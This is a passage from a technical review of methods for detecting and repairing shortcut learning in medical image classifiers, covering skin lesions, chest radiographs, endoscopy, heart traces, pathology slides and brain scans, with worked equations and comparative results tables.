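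In the example, $\beta' = 3$ and $\gamma' = -3$. They still add up to the neuron's output of zero, but the ruler's contribution is still passed to the later layers of the calculation. CDEP penalises whatever part of it reaches the final score.

Both methods need outlines of the artefact, which take a long time to draw. Pahde and colleagues tried RRR with masks generated automatically from a concept direction. In a VGG16 network that had learned an inserted microscope ring, these masks raised accuracy on images with the ring from 25% to 70–73%, compared with 73% for exact masks. In a ResNet50, accuracy was 43–44% with the automatic masks and 51% with exact ones. A large vision-language model might reduce the labelling further. Koebler (2026), in *LVLM Aided Alignment of Task Specific Vision Models*, reports using one to make small image models less dependent on spurious features without detailed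 human feedback.

No mask can isolate a tint that covers the whole photograph. For such cues, an engineer can penalise the concept direction instead. Right Reason Class Artifact Compensation (RR-ClArC), which Dreyer and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the loss

$$L_{\text{RR-ClArC}} = \left( \nabla_a [m \cdot f(a)] \cdot v \right)^2$$

$a$ is a layer's activations, $v$ is the artefact's direction, and $f(a)$ contains the scores that the later layers compute from $a$. The vector $m$ now holds one weight per diagnosis. If the gradient of the melanoma score is $(0.8, 0.5)$ and $v$ is $(1,0)$, the penalty for that score is $0.8^2 = 0.64$. Training might change the gradient to $(0.1, 0.5)$, which would cut the penalty to 0.01 and leave the second neuron's influence unchanged.

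Setting an entry of $m$ to zero exempts the corresponding diagnosis from the removal. For example, an engineer could stop redness from counting towards a nevus but still let it count towards vascular lesions, which really are red.

Delzer and Bender recommend computing the direction from images with the same diagnosis, such as nevi with and without rulers, so that it doesn't include the difference between diagnoses.

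Adversarial unlearning needs labels for the artefact but no inspection of the network. A second classifier tries to identify the artefact from the main network's activations, and the main network trains to make it fail:

$$L_{\text{main}} = L_{\text{class}} - \lambda L_{\text{artefact}}$$

The second classifier can equally try to identify the camera or dermatoscope, which may catch differences between instruments that people cannot see.

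Unlearning an artefact is a stricter goal than a repair needs, because it tries to stop the network from encoding the artefact at all. Coloured patches appear only beside benign lesions, so any activations that carry information about the diagnosis also carry some about the patch, and removing the latter conflicts with keeping the former. Bissoto and colleagues tried this kind of unlearning with their seven labelled artefacts and concluded that debiasing methods were not yet ready to solve the problem in skin-lesion models.

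### Editing the activations of a finished network

Projective Class Artifact Compensation (P-ClArC), from Anders and colleagues, requires no training. It inserts an extra step after one layer that gives every image the same component along the artefact's direction. If $v$ has length 1 and $z$ is the average activation of images without the artefact, the step replaces $a$ with

$$a' = (I - vv^\top)a + vv^\top z = a - (v \cdot a - v \cdot z)\,v$$

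For $a = (3,1)$, $v = (1,0)$ and $z = (0.5,1)$, the component along $v$ is 3 and its clean average is 0.5. The step subtracts the difference of 2.5:

$$a' = (3,1) - 2.5\,(1,0) = (0.5,1)$$

The second number keeps the image's own value, so an activation of $(3,4)$ would become $(0.5,4)$. Later layers can no longer use differences along $v$, because every image now has the value 0.5 there.

Whether the repair works can depend on which direction is removed. In the earlier two-neuron example, a ruler shifted the activations by $(1,0)$, while the best probe had weights along $(1,-1)$. Projecting out the probe's direction would leave a shift of $(0.5,0.5)$. If the melanoma score rises equally with both neurons, the ruler would still raise it by as much as before. Pahde and colleagues therefore recommend pattern-based directions for repairs.

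Augmentative ClArC (A-ClArC) adds the artefact to every image instead of removing it. It uses the same formula but replaces $z$ with the average activation of images that contain the artefact. If that average is $(3.2,1)$, a clean activation of $(0.5,2)$ becomes $(3.2,2)$. The artefact no longer distinguishes one image from another, but the later layers still use it as evidence until they are trained further.

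Anders and colleagues' experiment with the patch direction suggests that, without that retraining, A-ClArC for coloured patches would produce a classifier that classified almost every lesion as a nevus.

The engineer has to keep the earlier layers fixed during this retraining and any retraining that follows P-ClArC. Otherwise, those layers could learn to encode the patch along a new direction, and the inserted step would no longer affect it.

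A single direction may not capture the whole cue. Iterative nullspace projection removes one direction, trains a new probe to look for remaining traces of the cue, removes the new probe's direction too, and repeats. SpuFix makes a smaller change. It sets the activation along a suspect direction to zero only when it is positive, so that the cue can no longer add to the score for a diagnosis. Both methods may also remove useful information.

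### Collateral damage

A projection can also remove evidence that comes from the lesion, because a lesion can produce activations along the artefact's direction. Suppose a ruler raises only the first of two neurons, while dark pigment raises both, along $(0.6,0.8)$. A heavily pigmented melanoma without a ruler might have the activation $(3,4)$. If the melanoma score is $0.6a_1 + 0.8a_2$, this image scores 5.0. P-ClArC changes its activation to $(0.5,4)$, which lowers the score to 3.5.

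Reactive P-ClArC reduces this damage by editing only images that meet a condition, such as containing the artefact. It would leave the pigmented melanoma at 5.0 if the test for rulers works. A test that used the first neuron alone would wrongly flag the pigment as a ruler, but a probe with weights $(0.8,-0.6)$ would not, because it gives 0 for any amount of pigment and a positive value for a ruler.

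The condition can also be the predicted diagnosis, which helps when a feature is an artefact for one disease but valid evidence for another. Ordinary P-ClArC cannot be applied to one diagnosis and not the other.

But the reactive variant protects only the images it doesn't modify. If the same melanoma lies beside a ruler that adds 2.5 to the first coordinate, its activation is $(5.5,4)$, and the projection still reduces it to $(0.5,4)$. Subtracting the ruler's typical effect of 2.5 would give $(3,4)$ and keep the pigment's contribution, but it would leave part of the cue in images where the ruler had a stronger effect than usual.

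### Repairing reliance on an inserted ring

Pahde and colleagues compared these methods on their ISIC 2019 networks that had learned the inserted microscope ring as a shortcut. They measured accuracy across the eight diagnoses on clean test images and on poisoned ones, which all had the ring. They gave the unrepaired network the same further training as the penalised ones, but without the penalty, so extra training alone does not explain the differences.

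The table gives clean accuracy first and poisoned accuracy second. The RRR figures use exact masks of the ring.

| Repair | ResNet50 | VGG16 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% / 28% | 85% / 25% | 81% / 27% |
| RRR | 84% / 51% | 82% / 73% | 77% / 59% |
| RR-ClArC | 86% / 76% | 82% / 64% | 81% / 31% |
| P-ClArC | 82% / 59% | 42% / 58% | 81% / 30% |
| Reactive P-ClArC | 87% / 60% | 84% / 59% | 81% / 30% |

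RR-ClArC was clearly the best repair for ResNet50. It recovered 48 of the 59 percentage points of accuracy lost to the ring and lowered clean accuracy by only one point, about 25 of the roughly 2,500 test images. RRR did better than RR-ClArC in the other two networks.

P-ClArC cut VGG16's accuracy on clean images from 85% to 42%. An ideal projection would barely change these images, since they should already lie near the clean average. The drop suggests that images without the ring vary a lot along the projected direction and that the network uses this variation for diagnosis. The reactive variant restored accuracy on clean images to 84%. Accuracy on poisoned images stayed almost the same as with P-ClArC, as expected, because every poisoned image has the ring and still goes through the projection.

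These figures may also help explain why poisoned accuracy stayed low after the edit. In VGG16, the projection lowers accuracy on images without a ring by 43 points, so lost lesion information could account for much of the remaining error. In ResNet50, it lowers that accuracy by only five points, which cannot explain a gap of 27 or 28 points between clean and poisoned accuracy. The ring probably still affects ResNet50's score through other directions, although it may also hide part of some lesions. Pahde and colleagues add that an edited network, unlike a retrained one, has no opportunity to learn another way of making the diagnosis.

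In the vision transformer, the repairs based on a concept direction helped very little. RR-ClArC's loss penalizes sensitivity along the direction, and the repair reduced the measured sensitivity from 1.47 to 0.00. However, poisoned accuracy rose only from 27% to 31%, so the direction evidently missed most of the ring's effect.

For RR-ClArC, Pahde and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ from 10 to 5 trillion and chose 5 billion for ResNet50 but 10 for the transformer. An engineer therefore cannot copy a setting from one network to another and needs good validation images to find a new one.

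All these accuracy figures come from experiments with an inserted ring, so they do not show how well the repairs would work on natural rulers or coloured patches, whose appearance varies more.

### The 2026 reproducibility study

In April 2026, Delzer and Bender compared five repair methods under harder conditions, with few training images and almost no exceptions to the misleading correlation. Three of the methods (CFKD, RR-ClArC and P-ClArC) are based on explanations of the network, and the other two require no explanations.

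One of these two, deep feature reweighting (DFR), retrains only the network's last layer on a small set in which every combination of class and cue is equally common. It assumes that the earlier layers already encode the right features and that the last layer merely gives the cue too much weight. The other, group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), divides the images into the same combinations, or groups, and concentrates training on the groups with the highest loss:

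$$\min_\theta \max_g \left( L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right)$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $L_g$ is the average loss in group $g$, and $n_g$ is the number of images in that group. The second term gives small groups extra priority. With $C=1$, it is 0.35 for a group of 8 images and 0.05 for a group of 392. In practice, the algorithm updates on all the groups at once and gradually gives more weight to those with high losses, which is more stable than training on the worst group alone.

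Two of the five datasets are medical, Camelyon17 and Follicles, and neither shows skin.

| Dataset | Task | Misleading cue | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | Dark or bright square | Brightness of the background | No |
| CelebA Smiling | Smiling or unsmiling face | Opacity of an added watermark | No |
| CelebA Blond | Blond or other hair | Whether the person is a man or a woman | No |
| Camelyon17 | Healthy tissue or breast cancer metastasis | Colour cast that differs between two hospitals | Yes |
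| Follicles | Primordial or growing ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle | Yes |

For every dataset except Follicles, Delzer and Bender used 800 training and 200 validation images. In one version, 98% of the first class lacked the cue and 98% of the second class had it. This left 8 training and 2 validation images in each of the two rare groups. In the other version, the cue appeared in half of one class and 2% of the other, so only one group was rare.

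They left the Follicles dataset, which has 1,507 images, unchanged. A follicle's stage should be judged by its layers of cells, but a classifier that used only size would still be right for 82% of the images.

The starting point in each case was a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, trained from random weights. The main measure was the average of the accuracies in the four groups. A classifier that used only the cue would score 98% overall on the validation images of the first version. But it would score 100% in the two common groups and 0% in the two rare ones, an average of 50%, which is the same as guessing.

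The explanation-based repairs generally did better than DFR and Group DRO, and CFKD improved the classifiers most consistently. DFR and Group DRO probably did worse because some groups were so small. DFR needs equal numbers from each group, so when the smallest has only 8 images, it must set the weights of 512 features from 32 images in total. Group DRO can fail because a large network can memorise 8 images. Their loss then falls, the algorithm stops prioritising them, and the classifier keeps using the cue on new images.

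CFKD avoids this problem by creating images for the rare groups. It can work even if a group is empty, whereas DFR and Group DRO cannot. This matters for coloured patches, because the group of malignant lesions with patches is empty. RR-ClArC and P-ClArC could still estimate a direction from the nevi, which occur both with and without patches.

The result should be treated with some caution, because Bender also helped develop CFKD and introduced the Follicles dataset. CFKD depends on its teacher too. In experiments, an unbiased classifier can replace the expert, but an engineer who had an unbiased melanoma classifier would not need the repair. With eight diagnoses, the generator would have to produce changes between many pairs of classes, and a dermatologist would have to judge every change.

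The other four methods require labels showing which images contain the cue, so Delzer and Bender ran each one with the true labels and again with labels from SpRAy, which clusters the classifier's explanations. SpRAy performed poorly when the cue was complex or the imbalance was severe. In the first version, only 8 of the 400 training images in a class were exceptions. A watermark gives a compact, recognisable heatmap, but the difference between men's and women's faces involves hair, eyebrows, make-up and the shape of the chin, so the explanations do not form clear clusters.

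Even with perfect labels, the rare groups made it hard to choose between repaired models. With two validation images, a group's accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and one image changes the average group accuracy by 12.5 points. Suppose one repair is right for 80% of such images and another for 60%. If their errors are independent, the worse repair will do at least as well as the better one on two images 54% of the time. A choice of $\lambda$ or layer based on this result would therefore depend largely on chance.

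CFKD can partly avoid this problem by measuring how often the teacher agrees that a flipped image really changed class, which requires no rare images in the validation set. Delzer and Bender consider unreliable model selection a serious obstacle to using the other methods in safety-critical fields.

### Checking a repair

An engineer can create the missing validation images if software can insert the cue convincingly. Pasting a patch into several hundred melanoma images gives a far better estimate than two natural examples would. The engineer should use separate images, and ideally different patches, for the final test, because settings chosen on one type of patch may not work on another.

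The final test should compare each lesion with and without the artefact and report the results for each diagnosis. A repair that removes a false sign of melanoma may make the classifier miss melanomas it used to detect, even in images without the artefact. Repeating the test with an unfamiliar but harmless object pasted in would show how much of the remaining error comes from adding any object, rather than from the artefact itself.

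Heatmaps and concept scores cannot replace these tests. In Pahde and colleagues' ResNet50, RRR raised accuracy on poisoned images from 28% to 51%, but the share of relevance on the ring fell only from 55% to 53%, and the TCAV score moved slightly further from neutral. An engineer who relied on those two measures would have concluded that the repair had failed. In the transformer, the sensitivity score would have made RR-ClArC look completely successful.

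The engineer should also repeat the tests for the other known artefacts. A classifier that can no longer use rulers may rely more on ink or dark corners, since these may still reduce its training error. Testing it on photographs from a hospital that supplied no training images can then show whether the repair helps with real differences between clinics, including those that nobody thought to insert into the test images.

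## How far the methods carry over to other clinical images

Other clinical images have features comparable to the rulers and coloured patches in skin-lesion images. A chest radiograph may show a pacemaker or a line of text in the corner, and the colours of a pathology slide depend on the laboratory that stained it. Audits of internal activations need few technical changes to work on these images, because they start from the numbers inside the network. But it can be harder to recognise the cues they find and to show that the network uses them.

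The tests also differ in how realistic the shortcut is. Some researchers insert an artificial cue, as Pahde and colleagues did with the microscope ring. Others study a natural cue but select images so that the cue predicts the diagnosis better than it would in a hospital. In a few cases, both the cue and its link with the diagnosis arose naturally.

### Chest radiographs

Pahde and colleagues cite two early examples of bias in radiograph classifiers. In 2018, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues found that networks trained to detect pneumonia could predict which hospital system a radiograph came from. This could help them predict pneumonia, which was more common in some hospitals than in others. In 2021, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee found that COVID-19 classifiers relied on confounding features of the radiographs instead of signs of the disease.

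Pacemakers are a naturally occurring cue in CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 chest radiographs, because patients with an enlarged heart more often have one than healthy patients do. The concept direction that Pahde and colleagues fitted for pacemakers improved with depth in ResNet50, as it had in VGG16. In ResNet50, its average precision rose from 0.26 after the first block to 0.83 after the third. Early layers respond mostly to edges, and ribs and cables have bright edges too, so a pacemaker probably becomes distinguishable from them only after the network combines edges into larger shapes. In the vision transformer, average precision was 0.47 even in the last layer.

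At layer 10 of VGG16, clustering the neurons and clustering the explanations both picked out pacemakers. The network therefore detects them, and they have some relevance to its diagnoses. This experiment did not remove pacemakers from the images, so it is unknown how many diagnoses depend on them.

Pahde and colleagues brightened some radiographs that showed an enlarged heart, and the effect of this cue is much clearer. When they brightened every test image, the vision transformer's accuracy fell from 80% to 25%, and it reported an enlarged heart in 97% of the patients who did not have one. The cue was easy to detect with labels, because a concept direction ranked the brightened images almost perfectly at every layer tested in all three networks.

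Clustering the explanations revealed the brightening, but the map of neurons did not reveal it without labels. A neuron's example images usually share an object that a person can point to, whereas brightening changes the whole picture slightly.

#### Text in the corner

Hospitals often stamp radiographs with identifiers and labels. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, looked for the part of a network that responds to this naturally occurring cue. Each layer of a vision transformer has several attention heads, and each head separately controls how much information it takes from each tile of the image. Muhumuza and Kalenzi measured all 144 heads of a common transformer, ViT-Base/16, on 200 radiographs from a COVID-19 collection.

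On a radiograph with text in the top left corner, one head in layer 8 put 34.6% of its attention on a single corner tile. An even spread over the 196 tiles would give each one about 0.5%, and no other head put more than 12.4% on one tile. In 123 of the 200 radiographs, the layer 8 head attended more than twice as strongly to the corner as to the centre of the image. When software painted realistic tissue texture over the corner, attention to the corner fell in 158 images. Two other transformers had similar heads.

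Muhumuza and Kalenzi then switched the head off in a disease classifier trained on CheXpert, which changed 5% of its predictions.

| Heads switched off | Predictions changed where the head favours the corner | Predictions changed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The corner head | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| The three most focused heads | 9.8% | 11.7% |

If the classifier used the text through these heads, switching them off should have changed more predictions in the left-hand column. Muhumuza and Kalenzi infer that other parts of the network carry the same information, so switching off three heads does not remove it. This is possible, since pruning 40 neurons from the melanoma detector probably failed for the same reason, but a classifier that ignores the text would also give this result.

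Other findings fit that simpler explanation. The head already behaved this way in a network trained only on everyday photographs, so the behaviour cannot have come from a link between text and disease. The head seems to respond to strong contrast, because it also attended to a plain grey square placed over the text. Fine-tuning the whole network on radiographs barely changed the share of affected images, which went from 61.5% to 62.5%. Muhumuza and Kalenzi take this as a sign that the text remained useful, but training would also tend to leave the head unchanged if the classifier did not use its output.

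An auditor could help settle the question by running the painted-over radiographs through the disease classifier and counting how many diagnoses change. The reported rise in attention to the lungs, by a factor of 1.52 in affected images, is not a substitute for this test, because a head's attention always adds up to 1. When the head's main target is removed, the attention it received has to go elsewhere.

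#### Chest drains and automated agents

A collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, can be fatal. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that is clearly visible on a radiograph. A classifier that relies on the drain to detect the condition will identify patients who are already being treated and may miss those who still need treatment.

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), Fel, Kowal and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire tested whether automated agents could find this shortcut.

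1. They selected 1,152 CheXpert radiographs, each from a different patient. Half showed both a pneumothorax and a drain, and the other half showed neither. The drain is a natural cue, but this selection made it a perfect predictor.
2. They passed the radiographs through RAD-DINO, an encoder for radiographs whose weights they kept frozen, and trained a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 features on its output.
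3. They kept the 120 features that best separated radiographs with a pneumothorax from those without.
4. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, described each feature and gave it a score from 0 to 10. One agent had to say whether the feature marked a tube, drain, catheter or line. Another had to say whether it marked anything other than real evidence of a pneumothorax. Neither saw any drain labels.
5. Features with a score of at least 8 went into the next step, 24 from the tube agent and 38 from the general one. Fel and colleagues used them to rank 600 radiographs within each diagnosis, then paired images from the top 40% with images from the bottom 40%.
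6. The average difference between the paired activations gave a concept direction. Further directions captured other ways in which the pairs differed, such as the drain's side and position.
7. They trained a linear classifier on the encoder's output, with a penalty on its sensitivity to these directions.

The general agent found the drains without a hint about tubes. It also flagged heart-monitor wires, printed text, and the image borders. The directions derived from each agent's choices included almost all of the direction that Fel and colleagues computed from real drain labels.

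To measure how well the repair worked, they divided the test patients into four groups, according to whether each patient had a pneumothorax and whether each had a drain, and reported the accuracy in the worst group. Ordinary training gave 33.3%, and training on data balanced across the groups gave 56.0%. Penalties based on the agents' directions matched the accuracy from balanced data and in several cases exceeded it.

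The test set is too small to rank the better methods with much confidence. Each group has only 25 patients, so one patient changes its accuracy by 4 points, and at 56% the sampling error is about 10 points. Reporting the worst of four small groups also lowers the score. A classifier whose true accuracy was 65% in every group would score about 55% on average. Even allowing for this, a classifier that scores 56% on a yes-or-no question is not usable for detecting collapsed lungs. The experiment does show that the agents found the shortcut and that the penalty reduced the classifier's reliance on it.

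The process also needed more drain labels than the agents' role suggests. The 600 radiographs included 150 from each of the four groups, so someone had to know which images showed drains. The validation images used to choose the settings were balanced in the same way. In an ordinary archive, few patients without a pneumothorax would have a drain, so ranking the images within each diagnosis might find something other than drains. The agents still saved work, because they replaced the labels at the step where a person would otherwise have studied 120 features.

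It would be worth having radiologists score the same 120 features, because if an agent mislabelled a real sign of a collapsed lung as an artefact, the penalty would train the classifier to ignore that sign.

#### A patient's sex as a cue

Some cues, such as a patient's sex, affect the whole radiograph, so an auditor cannot cut them out or paste them in. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compares ways to stop networks from using a patient's sex to detect fluid around the lungs in CheXpert.

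Several of the methods split the encoder's output into two parts. One part, $z_1$, has to predict the disease, and the other, $z_2$, has to predict the patient's sex. A penalty $D$ discourages the two parts from carrying the same information:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda D(z_1, z_2)$$

One choice of $D$ is distance correlation, which is zero only if the two parts are statistically independent. It can therefore detect nonlinear relationships that a single concept direction would miss.

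The more strongly sex and disease coincided in the training data, the more the networks relied on the shortcut. The best repair combined a penalty on the network with extra copies of the rare combinations in the training data. Müller and Berens also found differences inside the networks that did not show up in the classification scores, which is a reason to inspect a repaired network as well as test it. They ran the same comparison on retinal scans with an artificial cue.

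These methods require a label for the cue on the training images. Labels for sex are easy to get because hospitals record it, but an unknown quirk of the equipment is much harder to label.

### Endoscopy and heart traces

In the HyperKvasir endoscopy images that Pahde and colleagues used, the natural cue is the insertion tube, which appears mainly in images without disease. Much of this correlation may arise because the "no disease" group includes retroflexed views of the stomach and rectum, in which the endoscope is bent back so that its own tube is visible.

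In VGG16, clustering grouped many of the images with a tube, but the group did not stand out from the rest. PCX, which describes the main ways a network reaches a diagnosis, found a prototype whose representative images all showed the tube. However, none of the neurons most relevant to this prototype was clearly specific to the tube. The network may have grouped the images by something else they share, such as the shape of the stomach seen from that angle, although an auditor who looked only at the images would probably have blamed the tube.

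The timestamp that Pahde and colleagues inserted into some images with disease was easier to find. In ResNet50, they found it with every search they tried on the explanations and neurons. Some supposedly clean images also scored highly on the timestamp direction, and these turned out to contain similar marks.

The vision transformer was harder for PCX, which searches without labels and found no prototype that relied mainly on the timestamp. The network did use the timestamp, since putting one on every test image lowered its accuracy from 93% to 42%. It also encoded the timestamp in its last layer, where a concept direction ranked the timestamp images with an average precision of 0.90.

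The table shows how well the repairs worked for the two inserted image cues. The first figure is accuracy on clean test images, and the second is accuracy with the cue on every image. RR-ClArC is the penalty on a concept direction and P-ClArC is the projection, as in the comparison on skin images.

| Cue and network | No repair | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Reactive P-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp, ResNet50 | 97% / 62% | 97% / 96% | 83% / 92% | 97% / 92% |
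| Timestamp, VGG16 | 97% / 67% | 96% / 95% | 78% / 88% | 97% / 89% |
| Timestamp, vision transformer | 93% / 42% | 93% / 42% | 93% / 43% | 93% / 42% |
| Brightness, ResNet50 | 81% / 44% | 82% / 79% | 72% / 76% | 81% / 76% |
| Brightness, VGG16 | 83% / 53% | 83% / 82% | 77% / 78% | 83% / 78% |
| Brightness, vision transformer | 80% / 25% | 80% / 31% | 80% / 32% | 80% / 32% |

RR-ClArC removed nearly all the harm in the two convolutional networks, which is better than it did for the microscope ring on skin images. Plain projection lowered clean accuracy on endoscopy images by 14 points in ResNet50 and 19 in VGG16, so the timestamp's direction evidently also carried information about the disease. Restricting the edit to images with the cue avoided this loss.

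After plain projection, both networks did better on endoscopy images with a timestamp than on those without one. If the edit had removed the cue completely, they should have done about equally well on both. Perhaps the timestamp still pushed some predictions towards disease, offsetting errors the edit had caused in the other direction and so partly explaining the better result.

In the transformer, neither the penalty nor the projections helped much with either cue. They also helped little with the ring on skin images, so this failure seems to depend more on the network than on the type of image.

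The audit works in much the same way on heart traces, although they are not images. In PTB-XL, a set of ten-second, 12-lead heart recordings, the condition with the inserted signal was left ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber. With the signal in every test recording, the projection cut the false-positive rate for this condition from 43% to 2%, and clean accuracy stayed at 96%. RR-ClArC reduced the rate to 9%, and a penalty on the affected second of the recording reduced it only to 32%.

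Overall accuracy fell only from 96% to 94% when the signal was present, so it barely revealed the fault. The network reports on 23 conditions. If accuracy is an average over all of them, wrong answers for 43% of patients on one condition lower it by at most 43/23, or just under 2 points. An auditor of such a network therefore needs to check each condition separately.

The heart traces were probably an easy test for projection, because the signal always had the same value and occupied the same second of the same lead. Real interference can appear in any lead at any time and can overlap with the part of the heartbeat that a cardiologist needs to see.

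### Pathology slides

The obvious natural cue on a pathology slide is the laboratory that made it, because stains and scanners differ between hospitals and leave a colour cast over the whole slide. If one hospital sends more cancer slides to the archive than another, a classifier can use that hospital's colours as a shortcut. The breast cancer images in Delzer and Bender's comparison of repairs contained such a cue, but Delzer and Bender knew which hospital each image came from and had selected the images to strengthen the correlation between hospital and cancer.

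A heatmap is of little use for a cue that is present throughout an image. In *SCALE*, Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about genuine signs of disease. If a classifier labels a slide of colon tissue as free of cancer, the evidence for that label may be spread over the entire slide, and a heatmap that highlights all of it explains nothing. Their method instead redraws parts of the slide to show what would change the label.

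1. Software cuts the slide into tiles, and an encoder turns each tile into 1,536 numbers.
2. A sparse autoencoder rewrites these numbers as a few active features out of 12,288. It learned the features from 141.1 million tiles, taken from 10,484 slides of 32 types of cancer.
3. The user picks a feature associated with the other diagnosis. The method selects the tiles to which the classifier pays most attention and moves their activations towards a typical example of that feature.
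4. An image generator draws the altered tiles, and the classifier scores the slide again.

On 134 slides, the score for the target diagnosis generally rose as SCALE altered more of the tissue. Redrawing about 6% of the tiles was enough for the classifier to label normal colon tissue as cancerous with near certainty. In head and neck cancers, the score for human papillomavirus infection passed 0.5 only after SCALE had redrawn half of the tiles. In a blinded review, six pathologists judged SCALE's images more plausible than those from earlier methods in 91.7% of comparisons.

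SCALE tests whether the classifier uses a feature by having it score an altered slide. Neither a heatmap nor a list of features can test this. Qin and colleagues applied SCALE to tissue patterns such as glands and abnormal cell nuclei, and did not set out to test for stains. A pathologist's judgment that the altered slides look plausible would not rule out a stain shortcut, because tissue from another laboratory also looks plausible.

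Differences in staining between hospitals could affect the test without being noticed. SCALE moves each tile towards a complete typical example, because changing one feature on its own often caused unintended changes. If the typical examples of a cancer came mostly from one hospital, the redrawn tile might acquire that hospital's colours along with the new glands. To check this, an auditor could use typical examples from several hospitals, or compare the classifier's response before and after software restores the redrawn tile's original colours.

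### Brain scans

The most complete natural example comes from brain scans. Rane and colleagues trained a network to recognise binge drinkers from structural MRI scans of middle-aged and older UK Biobank participants. Earlier research had found that this was possible in adolescents. The network classified 60.0% of participants correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, which might have suggested that drinking slightly alters brain structure.

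The audit used ICON, which divides the variance of each layer among labelled cues and the outcome. The labels covered 30 possible cues, including the participants' health, their social circumstances and the scanner. Sex explained a growing share of the variance from the earliest layer to the output, where it explained more than any other cue. Once ICON had accounted for sex, binge drinking explained essentially no additional variance.

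Simple arithmetic makes this result plausible. The correlation between sex and binge drinking in the data was about 0.23. If half of the participants were men and half were binge drinkers, a classifier that knew only a person's sex would have an accuracy of

$$\frac{1 + 0.23}{2} = 61.5\%$$

This is slightly more than the network achieved from the whole scan.

Rane and colleagues then retrained the network on a subsample in which sex and binge drinking were uncorrelated, and accuracy fell to 53.3%. Some of that drop may come from having fewer scans to learn from. The 3.3 points above chance could reflect a small real effect of drinking or another cue. A different type of network trained on the original data also relied mainly on sex, so the problem probably lies in the data.

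ICON's rule for shared variance is unlikely to have hidden a real sign of drinking, because drinking and sex have a correlation of 0.23 and so share only about 5% of their variance. Linear probes were much less useful. Like ICON, they ranked sex highly, but they also assigned importance to body mass index, past addiction and binge drinking itself.

The other audit examined a network that predicts a person's age from a brain scan, with an average error of 2.89 years. Researchers hope the difference between predicted and actual age, called the brain-age gap, will reveal brains that disease has aged early. ICON attributed about 77% of the variance in the prediction to actual age and less than 1% to other labelled cues, leaving about 22% unexplained. In the first rounds of training, the position of the scanner explained more of the variance than age did, but age explained more later in training.

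Linear probes gave a different picture, with employment status as the most important cue after age, followed by sex. That could simply be because older people are more likely to be retired. Rane and colleagues used two further tests to decide between the methods:

- They compared the network's errors on unusual groups of participants with its errors on matched controls. This was possible for six of the eight cues that either method had ranked highly, and the average error never changed by more than 0.069 years, or about 25 days.
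- They tested whether the prediction still depended on each cue once they had accounted for age and the other cues. It did for three of them: the date of the scan, reaction time and how often the person drank alcohol. These were the three that ICON had ranked highest after age.

This is good evidence that the network predicts age mostly from age-related features. It is weaker evidence about the brain-age gap, because the gap is the part of the prediction that actual age does not explain. That part makes up about 23% of the variance, and the labelled cues account for less than a twentieth of it. The rest could be disease, ordinary error or a shortcut that nobody labelled. Doctors who want to use the gap most need an audit of this remainder.

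### What decides whether an audit carries over

How well the methods carry over depends less on the type of image than on the properties of the cue and what the auditor knows about it. The table compares the cues on some of these points.

| Cue | Can a person see it? | Extent | Source of labels | Evidence that the network uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker | Yes | Local | Other researchers' annotations | Relevance scores only |
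| Brightness | Hardly | Whole image | Known from insertion | Accuracy falls when researchers add it |
| Text in the corner | Yes | Local | None | No specific effect when heads are off |
| Chest drain | Yes | Local | Detection software | Low accuracy in the worst group |
| Timestamp | Yes | Local | Known from insertion | Accuracy falls when researchers add it |
| Signal in heart trace | Yes | Local | Known from insertion | False positives rise when researchers add it |
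| Sex in brain scans | Not readily | Diffuse | Participants' records | Accuracy falls when sex no longer predicts the outcome |

A cue that a person can see and name is easier to find, but an audit can also find one that people can't see if it is in the participants' records. The Goodfire agents could recognise drains because a drain looks like a tube in every image. Few people could tell a man's brain from a woman's on a scan, yet sex was the clearest shortcut because the records contained it. Cues that are neither visible nor recorded are difficult to find, and any in the brain-age network would be part of the unexplained 22%.

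Whether a cue is local or diffuse mainly affects which method to use. Heatmaps and masks suit a local cue such as a timestamp, but diffuse cues such as brightness, stain or sex call for concept directions or ICON. In the convolutional networks, RR-ClArC repaired the brightness shortcut almost as well as the timestamp one. Local cues can also mislead auditors, as the endoscope tube did, because an obvious object draws attention away from the rest of the view.

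The most serious obstacle is that a biasing feature can be entangled with the disease, and this can occur with any type of image. Chest drains are used to treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), so the two will appear together in every hospital's archive. Some patients with pacemakers have an enlarged heart because of the condition that required the device. The auditor then needs images of the exceptions, such as patients with a drain but no pneumothorax. Fel and colleagues could find 150 of these for their ranking because CheXpert is so large. Sex and binge drinking were easier to separate because they were only weakly correlated.

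A network can also entangle a cue with disease even if the two are unrelated in the world. Timestamps have nothing to do with the bowel, but projecting the timestamp out of the activations made the endoscopy network worse at diagnosis. The same edit did no visible harm to the network for heart traces.

A model that names features can save a lot of work but isn't always necessary. A general-purpose language model recognised tubes, wires and printed text in radiographs, so everyday objects may not need a specialised model such as WhyLesionCLIP. Its success with drains is little evidence that it would recognise a subtle change in exposure. For heart traces, Pahde and colleagues looked at the signals that activated each neuron, and the inserted signal was easy to spot. The labels for the brain scans came from records, so no features had to be named.

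Almost every success depended on labelled examples. Researchers needed them to find the concept directions, to use ICON and to measure how well a repair worked on test images. The automated agents also needed labels for the groups of radiographs. A few hundred labelled cases can be enough, as they are for ICON. A hospital that wants to audit a classifier could therefore make a lot of progress by recording the scanner, the laboratory and any visible devices for a few hundred patients.

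Access to the weights helps most with the search for unknown cues. All the clustering and naming methods need the network's activations, and the penalties need its gradients. But an auditor who can only submit images and read the answers can still brighten a radiograph, remove the text from its corner, or compare errors between groups of patients. These tests also provide the most direct evidence that a network uses a cue. Muhumuza and Kalenzi had full access to their networks and could locate the head that attends to text, but changing the input images would have shown more clearly whether the text affects the diagnosis.

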